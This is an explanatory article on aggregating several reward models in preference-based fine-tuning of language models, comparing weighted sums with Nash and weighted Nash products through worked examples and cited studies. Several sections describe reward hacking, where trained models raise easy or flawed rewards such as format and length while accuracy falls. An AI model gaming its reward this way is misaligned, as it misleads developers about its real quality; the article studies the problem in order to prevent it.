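# Nash and weighted Nash aggregation of reward models in preference-based fine-tuning

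## Why models are trained on several rewards, and how one reward comes to dominate

Nash aggregation combines several scores of the same text into one by multiplying them, whereas most developers of language models add them. It comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining between people who must agree on a single outcome. A weighted form gives some scores more influence than others. Developers use the method in fine-tuning, where they adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that its responses are helpful, safe and accurate. This kind of fine-tuning trains the model to raise a single score, so the result depends heavily on how developers calculate that score.

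### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference-based fine-tuning starts from judgements about which of two responses is better, which most people can make even though nobody has a formula for a good response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a person (or a second language model standing in for a person) picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and they fit a reward model to these choices. Third, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the early pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 prompts for the third.

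A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training minimises the average of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the predicted probability of the response the judge chose. The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and about 3.05 when the rejected one does, so confident mistakes influence the fit most.

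The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero on a reward model's scale is arbitrary. This is harmless when developers add scores but causes problems when they multiply them, because a product depends on where zero lies.

The reward model only approximates the judges, and it approximates them worst on text unlike the text in its training data. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty and maximise

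average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. A response that has become four times as likely contributes log 4, or about 1.4, to the average, and the divergence is zero when the two models are identical. A larger β keeps the new model closer to its starting point. Lambert reports that most implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, though it only slows a model in learning to exploit the errors of a learned score.

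Many experiments on combining rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The language model writes several responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### Several evaluators for one response

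A single overall score hides differences between responses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, point out that it is hard to rate a response consistently with one score when safety alone covers privacy, discrimination, violence and other concerns. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, suspect that a reward model trained only on "chosen" and "rejected" labels misses finer differences in quality, and they add scores for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. In mathematics and programming, some scores come from ordinary software that checks the final answer or the length of the response. Here, "evaluator" means any source of a separate score.

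Each evaluator can also represent a different group of people. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons at once gives one ranking of responses, even if the judges fall into groups with different tastes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, choosing among three responses. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, type 3 prefers the third to the second, and each type is indifferent about the remaining pairs. If type 1 is very slightly rarer than the others, the pooled reward model scores the first response slightly above the rest, and training that only maximises the score leads the model to produce that response every time. If type 1 is very slightly more common, the model produces the second response instead. Using a separate evaluator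 for each type keeps the disagreement visible, and the developer then has to decide how to settle it.

Munos and colleagues replace the single score with a fitted model of pairwise preferences and search for a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a language model and wins when judges prefer its responses. In the example above, the equilibrium gives each of the three responses a probability close to one third. Nash bargaining is a separate idea that involves no contest between language models. Several parties with their own scores look for one outcome they can all accept, and the chosen outcome is the one that maximizes the product of their gains.

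### The weighted sum

The usual way to get from many scores to one is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes this as the main practical workaround for the fact that no single model can maximise every reward at once.

ENCORE, a method by Li and colleagues, combines rewards for ten safety rules in a weighted sum. They chose the rules from a pool of a hundred; one of them requires that a response avoid stereotypes of race, gender or sexual orientation. Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on every rule. Li and colleagues then trained a smaller reward model with one output for each rule and added the outputs with weights that sum to one. The weight on a rule is proportional to exp(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings, a measure of how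 evenly they spread over the scale. This gives less weight to rules with evenly spread ratings, which Li and colleagues had found to predict human choices badly. On one of their two data sets, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96.

On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, ENCORE ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly. Equal weights reached 85.5%, and the better of two single-output reward models reached 82.7%. Compared with equal weights, ENCORE raised accuracy from 79.4% to 91.9% on one of the five tasks and by at most two points on each of the other four. These figures measure how well it ranks finished responses. Li and colleagues did not train a language model against the sum.

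ENCORE's weights depend on how each rule's ratings are spread over the whole data set, so they do not change when a particular response breaks a rule badly. With ten equal weights, a response that scores 0 on privacy and 1 on the nine other rules gets 0.9 and beats a response that scores 0.85 on all ten. ENCORE's entropy-based weights change how much each rule counts, but high scores on some rules can still offset a very low score on another.

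### How a sum permits single-dimension overfitting

Single-dimension overfitting occurs when training raises one reward, often the easiest to raise, while other rewards or the true quality of the responses stagnate or fall. An invented example shows how summing the rewards allows this. A user asks for a tax deadline, the model writes three responses, and three equally weighted evaluators score each response from 0 to 1.

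| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Accuracy | Sum | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain and vague | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.22 |
| Warm, detailed, wrong date | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | +1.22 |
| Plain, somewhat more exact | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |

The response with the wrong date gets all the reinforcement. The more accurate one gets none because its total reward equals the group's average. If the language model can write warmly more easily than it can get dates right, warm responses with wrong dates will become more common in the next round, and the total reward will rise while accuracy falls. The KL penalty offers little protection because it measures how far the model has moved, regardless of which reward the movement increased.

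This is possible because the rewards trade off at a constant rate. With equal weights, a 0.3 gain on another reward always offsets a 0.3 loss on accuracy, whether accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6 or from 0.3 to 0. That is reasonable if the developer would accept the trade at every level of accuracy. Few people would accept it in an answer about a tax deadline, because a friendly tone has some value in a correct answer but almost none in a wrong one.

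Zhang and colleagues argue that using several attribute scores already makes such behaviour harder, because a model cannot reach the top overall score through helpfulness alone. This is true of the top score, but the model scores well below it for most of training. There, the average still rises whenever the model gains more points on some attributes than it loses on others.

Doubling the weight on accuracy in the table would bring the sums to 2.4, 2.3 and 2.6 and put the wrong date last. In practice, raising this weight has only partly fixed the problem. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with rewards for a correct answer, for the prescribed format and for keeping within a length limit. The model averaged 55.9% accuracy on three benchmarks before this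 training, 37.5% after training with equal weights, and 45.9% after training with the weight on accuracy doubled relative to the other two.

### An easy reward, a large reward, a wrong reward

Each of the three rewards in that experiment was sound, but format and length were much easier to satisfy than mathematics. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so format and length together must have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2. Yuan and colleagues explain that the model did not recover because, once short, well-formatted, wrong answers fill a GRPO group, hardly any correct answers remain to compare them with, and the signal favouring correctness fades.

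Equal weights do not always cause this damage. With PPO, an older training algorithm that estimates expected reward with a separate value model, the same equal-weight sum ended at 54.3% accuracy. An easy reward does harm mainly when a model can raise it separately from the others. When the rewards were scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, equal weights did almost as well as the adaptive weights that Yuan and colleagues propose, scoring 78.9 out of 100 against 79.5.

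Differences in scale can also cause imbalance. In one tool-calling experiment in *SAW* (2026), the format reward is either 0 or 1 and the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. When the two are added with equal weights, correctness can change the total by six points and format by only one. This may well help here, because correctness matters more. If the ranges were swapped, format would dominate correctness even if both were equally easy to learn. GRPO divides by the standard deviation only after the rewards are added, so it does not correct the imbalance. A reward's influence is its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary within a group.

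Developers can standardise each reward separately before adding, which puts the rewards on a common scale, but an easy reward keeps its advantage. If seven of eight responses have the correct format, the one failure receives a standardised format score of −2.65, a strong training signal for something the model has nearly mastered. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem and reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. Like the method of Yuan and colleagues, this keeps the sum and adjusts its weights during training, as an alternative to multiplying the rewards.

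A reward can also be wrong and give high scores to bad responses. The result is called reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues use a standard test for it, which checks whether the score from the reward model used in training (the proxy) rises while the score from a more trusted model (the gold model) falls. Adding evaluators does not always help. When Zhang and colleagues combined an overall reward model with a separately trained attribute model, the combination resisted reward hacking during PPO training better than two earlier methods did. But when they used it to pick the best of many finished responses, it did worse than the overall reward model alone, because the attribute model had learned from too little good data and made the joint score less reliable.

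These causes show up differently during training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of failed training runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises but outside evaluation worsens, Verma recommends looking at the separate reward components and auditing the model's behaviour. The components are enough to reveal an easy or oversized reward, because one score rises sharply while another falls. With a wrong reward, every component may look normal, and the fault then shows up only when someone reads the responses or scores them with an evaluator not used in training. If all the evaluators share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, no rule for combining their scores can correct it.

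## How the Nash product and its weighted form rank responses

Nash's rule comes from economics, where the problem was to find the agreement that two people should reach when both would gain from a deal but each prefers different terms. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described such a situation by a set of possible outcomes and a disagreement point. Each outcome is a pair of utilities (u₁, u₂), which measure how much each person values it. The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) gives the utilities the two people have if they reach no agreement. Nash proved that a few general conditions leave only one solution, the outcome that maximises

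(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

among those that both people find at least as good as disagreement.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack own nine objects and barter without money. In the solution, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, instead of giving it to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. The product depends on proportional changes, and giving up the ball lowers Bill's gain by a seventh while raising Jack's by a quarter.

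### The four axioms

Nash's conditions now usually appear as four axioms. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them for any number of parties:

- Pareto optimality: no other available outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they all get the same utility.
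- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in a different unit, or from a different zero, leaves the underlying agreement unchanged.
- Contraction independence: if some outcomes become unavailable but the solution is still available, it remains the solution. Nash's followers often call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof for two parties uses scale invariance to put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and to choose units so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1. We can then enlarge the set of outcomes to a symmetric region in which the utilities still add up to at most 2. In this region, symmetry requires equal utilities and Pareto optimality requires the largest equal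 pair, so the solution is (1, 1). Returning to the original set only removes other outcomes, so the solution remains (1, 1) by contraction independence.

To use the rule on text, developers treat each evaluator as a party, each response as an outcome and each score as a utility. The Nash product of a response is the product of all its gains uᵢ − dᵢ. The axioms become claims about how to choose between responses. Hardly anyone would object to Pareto optimality, which the plain sum also satisfies. Contraction independence is more controversial, and Kıbrıs notes that doubts about it led to a rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which compares each party's gain with the most that party could have gained.

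### Three responses under three rules

Suppose three evaluators score three responses from 0 to 1, and the disagreement point is zero for each.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Accuracy | Sum | Product | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 0.0855 | 0.441 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.2160 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
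| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.85 | 0.2205 | 0.604 | 0.45 |

A has the largest sum, C has the largest product, and B wins under the max-min rule because its lowest score is the highest of the three. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so it gives the same ranking on a scale that is easier to read. B's product is only slightly smaller than C's, while A's is clearly smaller than both.

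In GRPO training, the sum would give A an advantage of +1.34 and make it more likely. The product would give A −1.41, B +0.67 and C +0.74. For the three answers about a tax deadline, the products are 0.225 for the vague answer, 0.18 for the one with the wrong date and 0.27 for the more exact one. Multiplying lowers the wrong-date answer's advantage from +1.22 to −1.22 and raises the more exact answer's from 0 to +1.22.

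All three rules belong to what economists call the isoelastic family. Write gᵢ for the gain uᵢ − dᵢ, wᵢ for the weight of evaluator i, and α for a number that is zero or more. A response's value is

Σ wᵢ gᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ wᵢ log gᵢ when α = 1

At α = 0 this is the weighted sum. At α = 1 it is the logarithm of the weighted Nash product, which ranks responses as the product does. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches the max-min rule, which compares responses by their lowest gain. With equal weights, A comes first for α below about 0.21, C from there to about 1.31, and B above that. Nash's value of 1 is therefore a moderate choice, and a developer who worries more about low scores would rank B first.

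*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, that supports staying at α = 0. Suppose that each person's choices between lotteries, and society's, follow the standard rules of expected utility. Suppose also that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. Multiplying each response's scores violates the indifference condition. A coin toss between scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each of two evaluators 0.5 on average, the same as a sure (0.5, 0.5), but its average product is 0, while the sure response's is 0.25.

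How much this counts against the product depends on what the evaluators represent. If they represent people whose scores already reflect their attitudes to risk, Harsanyi's condition is reasonable. It is less convincing when the evaluators measure helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A developer may well prefer two tolerable answers to one helpful but dangerous answer and one safe but useless one, even if both pairs have the same average scores.

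The rules also agree more often than examples chosen to show their differences would suggest. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models into two-player games, compares the sum, the Nash product and the lowest payoff as measures of a good outcome. All three mostly ranked the same outcome highest, so the benchmark's main results use only the sum. The measures differed in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. The sum often gives mutual cooperation the same score as an outcome where one player gives way, while the Nash product and the lowest payoff rank mutual cooperation alone at the top.

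### What the weights do

The symmetric rule gives every evaluator the same influence. The weighted Nash product raises each gain to a power:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (u_K − d_K)^w_K

Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, derived a similar product for bargainers who do not know everything about each other. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, derived one more simply for the ordinary two-person problem by keeping all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. Kalai also showed that applying the symmetric rule to copies of the parties produces the weighted solutions. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, give the same ranking as an unweighted product with one copy of the helpfulness evaluator, one of the safety evaluator and three of the accuracy evaluator.

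These weights change the choice among the three responses, as the weighted geometric means show.

| Weights (helpfulness, safety, accuracy) | A | B | C | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.441 | 0.600 | 0.604 | C |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.600 | 0.537 | B |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.754 | 0.600 | 0.670 | A |

In the last row, A wins despite an accuracy score of 0.10. A response can win with a very low score from an evaluator that has little weight, so the weighted rule finds responses that are acceptable to the evaluators with most of the weight, but not necessarily to all of them.

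Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, show that the weighted Nash solution guarantees each party a minimum gain. The minimum comes from a lottery that picks one party as dictator, with probabilities equal to the weights. The dictator takes its best outcome and leaves the other party at the disagreement point. The weighted Nash solution gives both parties at least their expected gain from this lottery, and it is the only rule that does so while also satisfying contraction independence. The guarantee extends to more than two parties if the set of outcomes is convex. For an evaluator with weight 0.1, the minimum is a tenth of the largest gain available. The highest accuracy score among the three responses is 0.60, so the minimum is 0.06, and A's 0.10 is above it.

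A weighted sum can also rank any of the three responses first, but C comes first over a much narrower range of weights. If helpfulness and safety share the remaining weight equally, C wins only when the accuracy weight is between about 0.391 and 0.400. A wins below that range and B wins above it. With the Nash product, C wins when the accuracy weight is between about 0.156 and 0.349. Selecting a compromise response is therefore less sensitive to the exact weights under the product, which is useful when the right weights are unknown.

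One account in bargaining theory derives the weights from patience. Anbarci and Sun cite 1986 work by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky on two people making alternating offers. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which the more patient person has more weight. Patience is not a property of evaluators, so someone has to choose their weights. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that any weights in a social objective, including equal ones, express a value judgement. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that generates ordered lists of items, combines several objectives with a weighted geometric mean whose weights were tuned by experiment.

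### The value of raising one score

The logarithm of the weighted Nash product is

L = w₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + w₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + … + w_K log(u_K − d_K)

Only one term contains uᵢ, and the derivative of log x is 1/x, so the marginal value of score i is

∂L/∂uᵢ = wᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ)

In the logarithm of the weighted Nash product, the marginal value of a score is its weight wᵢ divided by its gain over the disagreement point, whereas in a weighted sum it is wᵢ at every score. With equal weights and a disagreement point of zero, the marginal values for response A are 0.35 for helpfulness, 0.37 for safety and 3.33 for accuracy. A small rise in accuracy is therefore worth 9.5 times as much as an equal rise in helpfulness. Even with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, accuracy has a marginal value of 1.00 in A, compared with 0.84 for helpfulness. If accuracy rose to 0.45, as in C, its marginal value under equal weights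 would fall to 0.74.

*C-MORAL* (2026), which fine-tunes language models to improve molecules on several properties at once, derives the same pattern for the geometric mean R of N scores, whose derivative with respect to score rⱼ is R/(N·rⱼ). It compares the geometric mean with a smooth approximation to the minimum, in which a parameter k sets how strongly the lowest score dominates. With k = 10, the smooth minimum would put 86% of the total gradient for response C on accuracy, and the product puts 44% there. The product therefore keeps some incentive to improve scores above the lowest.

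The marginal value directs training to the lowest score only when training can raise that score. Under GRPO, accuracy can improve only if some responses in a group are more accurate than others. When all of them have an accuracy of 0.10, a response that doubles the helpfulness score still doubles the product. An easy reward can therefore improve faster than a hard one under multiplication too, although multiplication penalizes a later drop in the hard reward far more.

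### Changing the unit or the zero of a score

Suppose the accuracy evaluator switches from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 10, so that A, B and C now score 1.0, 6.0 and 4.5 on accuracy. The sum now ranks B first instead of A. The max-min rule ranks A first instead of B, because A's lowest score is now its 0.90 for safety. All three products become ten times as large, so C still ranks first. No other value of α in the isoelastic family guarantees that the ranking stays the same when one evaluator's scores are rescaled.

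*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Changing a reward model's unit multiplies every Nash product in the group by the same factor, so it does not affect what the model being trained learns from the advantages.

Standardising each score before adding also removes the units, but *RVPO* (2026) observes that a high standardised score on length can still offset a very low one on format. Developers cannot multiply standardised scores instead, because every score below the group average is negative.

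Scale invariance extends to adding a constant to a score only if the disagreement point shifts by the same amount. A developer who multiplies raw scores sets the disagreement point at zero, perhaps without noticing. The next table keeps the original scores of A, B and C and changes only the disagreement point, which is the same for all three evaluators.

| Disagreement point | A | B | C | Highest |
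| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0855 | 0.2160 | 0.2205 | C |
| 0.4 | below it on accuracy | 0.0080 | 0.0045 | B |
| −5 (equivalent to adding 5 to every score) | 179.0 | 175.6 | 177.1 | A |

With the disagreement point at 0.4, A is excluded because its accuracy is below that minimum, and C scores poorly because its accuracy is only 0.05 above it. At −5, the Nash product ranks the responses as the sum does, because all the gains lie between 5.1 and 5.95 and the marginal values wᵢ/(uᵢ − dᵢ) are therefore nearly equal. Raising the disagreement point can thus change the Nash product from nearly a sum into a rule that imposes a strict minimum.

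This matters for reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. Replacing one reward model with another that predicts human choices identically could change which response has the highest product of raw scores. Raw scores can also be negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. A response with scores of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.9 has a raw product of 0.225, slightly more than C's.

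Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, deal with the arbitrary zero by setting each party's utility to zero at the disagreement point. For people, this point often has a factual basis, such as a firm's profit without the deal. An evaluator has no such fallback, and there are several candidates for its disagreement point. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a designer must specify this point but usually leaves it implicit.

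Zero is reasonable for a rubric on which 0 means worthless. For the output of a reward model it has no meaning.

Using the starting model's average score as the disagreement point makes each gain an improvement over what the model could already do. The arbitrary zero of a reward model's scale then no longer matters, because a constant added to its scores cancels in the subtraction. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses a similar idea for general optimisation problems with several losses. It first finds a solution in which the objectives compete, takes the losses there as the disagreement point, and then maximises the logarithm of the product of the improvements. This is harder to apply to text because many responses score below the starting average on at least one reward model. If three scores varied independently around their medians, only one response in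 eight from the starting model would exceed all three medians. This disagreement point also favours the reward model with the smallest gain, which may not be the one with the lowest score. If a model's safety score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the gain is only 0.02, so safety gets a very high marginal value even though the model is already safe.

A minimum standard, like the 0.4 above, makes sense when an evaluator's scores below some level are unacceptable. Someone has to set that level for each evaluator, for example by scoring responses that people consider barely acceptable. Responses just above the standard have tiny gains, so small errors in their scores have large effects.

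A fourth option is the lowest score in the comparison. GT-HarmBench uses each player's lowest payoff in the game. OneTrans-GSR rescales every objective within a group of sampled lists so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1, then raises very low values to a small floor. After rescaling, the scores' original units and zeros no longer matter, but the method gives up contraction independence. With a floor of 0.01 and equal weights, A, B and C get geometric means of 0.22, 0.05 and 0.41, so C wins. Without B in the group, C would have the lowest helpfulness and safety scores, its geometric mean would drop to 0.05, and A would win with 0.22.

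A nonlinear transformation of a score has a different effect from stretching or shifting its scale. Taking the square root of a score before multiplying, for example, is the same as halving its weight. Garrido-Merchán shows the same effect in a bargaining problem where two parties divide a pie. One values a share x at x, while the other is risk-averse and values the remainder at √(1 − x). The Nash solution gives two thirds of the pie to the first party. A nonlinear transformation that maps raw rewards to the range from 0 to 1 may similarly change the evaluators' influence, even if the stated weights stay the same.

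### A list of responses is not a convex set

Nash's theorem assumes that the set of outcomes is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Kıbrıs explains the assumption with a couple who cannot agree whether to go to the park or the movies. They can toss a coin, and each person's utility from the coin toss is the average of their utilities from the two outings. With such lotteries, every average of two outcomes is also an outcome.

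A list of three responses doesn't include mixtures of them. If developers could choose a lottery over A, B and C and score it by its averages, the highest product would come from choosing C with probability two thirds and B with probability one third. The average scores would be 0.667, 0.667 and 0.5, with a product of 0.2222, slightly above C's 0.2205. A language model that gives several responses some probability is a lottery, so the theorem fits policy-level aggregation, where developers average each score before multiplying. When they instead multiply the scores of each response separately, they choose from a list without such mixtures.

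The Nash product can still rank a finite list of responses, but the proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms no longer applies. Qin, Shi and Tan (2015), in *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*, found that without convexity, solutions that satisfy the axioms other than symmetry still maximise a weighted Nash product, but there may be more than one maximum. They also found the exact condition that guarantees a single maximum for every choice of weights, and a problem with only two separate outcomes fails it. Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, gives other sets of axioms that lead to Nash's solution on domains that include finite lists.

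Symmetry also becomes weaker. Suppose a list contains only two responses, with scores of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). Their products are equal, but neither response treats the evaluators equally. Xu and Yoshihara therefore separate two requirements that coincide in Nash's original setting. The first is that swapping the parties' scores turns one solution into another, and the second is that all parties receive the same utility. The Nash product satisfies only the first. Exact ties are rare among real-valued scores, so the loss is mainly theoretical. Developers can still use the product as a scoring rule, but they cannot defend it by saying that Nash proved it to be the only fair one for a list of responses.

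### Training on the product or on its logarithm

A product and its logarithm rank finished responses identically, so either works for picking the best of several. They can lead to different models in training, because training raises the average reward over many responses. For example, one model's responses might have a geometric mean of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, while another's always have 0.4. The first model has the higher average geometric mean (0.5 against 0.4), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−0.92 against −1.20), because the logarithm penalises occasional very bad responses more heavily.

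The KL penalty makes the difference precise. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y, π(y) the new model's probability and R(y) the reward. The penalised objective is then

average of R(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Define a third distribution π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, in which Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for R(y) and substituting turns the objective into

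β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is π*. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites this unique closed-form solution for a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Now let uᵢ stand for the gain, with the disagreement point at zero, and let the reward be the logarithm of the weighted Nash product. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the optimum is

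π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × u₁^(w₁/β) × u₂^(w₂/β) × … × u_K^(w_K/β)

Each evaluator multiplies the starting model's probability for a response by its own factor. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes the ordinary KL-penalised optimum as a weighted geometric average of the starting model's preferences and the reward's. With a log-product reward, the starting model acts like one more evaluator with weight β, and its score is the probability it gave the response. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, a model trained with it will not match the formula exactly.

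If the starting model gives A, B and C equal probabilities and β is 0.1, the three optimal models differ as follows.

| Reward, with equal weights | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the three scores | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Geometric mean | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Logarithm of the geometric mean | 2% | 47% | 51% |

Multiplication accounts for most of the difference here, and the logarithm adds a little. A larger β weakens all three rewards. At β = 1, A would have 27% of the probability even with the logarithm.

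### Zeros, vetoes and floors

The two forms differ most when a score is zero. Under the log-product formula, any evaluator with positive weight, however small, can veto a response by scoring it zero, because the product is then zero and the optimal model never writes that response. If the reward is the product itself, a zero score gives a reward of 0, and exp(0/β) is 1, so the response becomes less likely only because better responses gain probability.

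*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on the reward √(UL), where U measures the user's welfare and L the model's. This form was chosen partly because the reward is zero if either U or L is zero, and partly because it favours improving the lower of the two. However, U and L are themselves weighted sums. Answer quality makes up half of U and 40% of L, and the rest comes from factors such as length and format. An answer with zero quality but perfect scores on everything else therefore gets U = 0.5 and L = 0.6, for a reward of about 0.55 out of 1. A developer who wants zero answer quality to guarantee zero reward would need to make quality a separate factor in the product.

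A veto also lets a single error change the score greatly. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which studies how to distribute resources while protecting personal data, uses the sum for this reason. One person with zero welfare forces both the Nash product and the minimum to zero, whatever everyone else has. Evaluators also make mistakes, and if the accuracy evaluator wrongly gave C 0.05 instead of 0.45, C's sum would fall by 22% and its product by 89%.

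Zero scores can stop a model from learning when rewards are multiplied. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) considers responses that must pass several checks, with a reward of 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise. This reward equals the product of the pass-or-fail scores. If no response in a group passes every check, they all get a reward of 0, so all GRPO advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from responses that passed only some checks.

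Developers avoid both problems with a floor, a small positive number δ that replaces any score below it. OneTrans-GSR applies the floor before taking the geometric mean. Zhu and colleagues instead add a small constant, which amounts to moving the disagreement point slightly below zero. Both methods keep the logarithm finite and give partly successful responses different rewards.

The size of the floor δ determines how much of the veto remains, because a zero from an evaluator with weight w reduces the weighted product only to δ^w times what a full score would give. For example, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a variant of A with an accuracy of 0 has a value of 0 without a floor. A floor of 0.01 raises this to 0.599, just below B's 0.600, and a floor of 0.05 raises it to 0.704, above C's 0.670. The choice of floor can therefore decide which response wins, particularly when the evaluator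 that gives the zero has little weight.

If all scores are pass-or-fail, putting a floor δ under the logarithm gives the model the same GRPO advantages as the ordinary weighted sum. Each failed check contributes wᵢ log δ to the reward and each passed check contributes zero, so the total is a constant plus a multiple of the weighted sum. GRPO's normalization removes both the constant and the multiple. Taking logarithms of a Nash product therefore makes a difference only if at least some evaluators give graded scores.

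## Choosing consensus statements by the product of predicted approval

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker et al., 2022) describes an early use of the Nash product with a language model, in which each evaluator represented one person. The DeepMind team tried to get a model to write statements that people with different opinions would all endorse. They compared choosing between drafts by the average, the product and the minimum of predicted approval, but people's ratings showed none of the differences the team had predicted.

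### From written opinions to a chosen statement

Participants worked in groups of up to five. Each person rated a position such as "The government should increase taxes on the rich" and then wrote a short opinion on it. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, received the question and all the opinions and wrote 16 draft consensus statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would like each draft, given the question and that person's opinion. A welfare function combined each draft's predicted scores into a single number, and the draft with the highest number became the group's statement.

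Bakker and colleagues trained both models on ratings from earlier participants, who scored drafts for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. They fine-tuned the drafting model on drafts with an average quality rating above 5 ("somewhat good"), using 1,525 of them in the first round and 3,880 in the second. They trained the reward model on pairs of drafts that the same person had rated at least two points apart, and had 10,434 such pairs by the second round.

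The welfare function came from the isoelastic family, so a single parameter, α, determined whether it was the average, the product or close to the minimum. Bakker and colleagues call these the utilitarian, Bernoulli-Nash and egalitarian functions.

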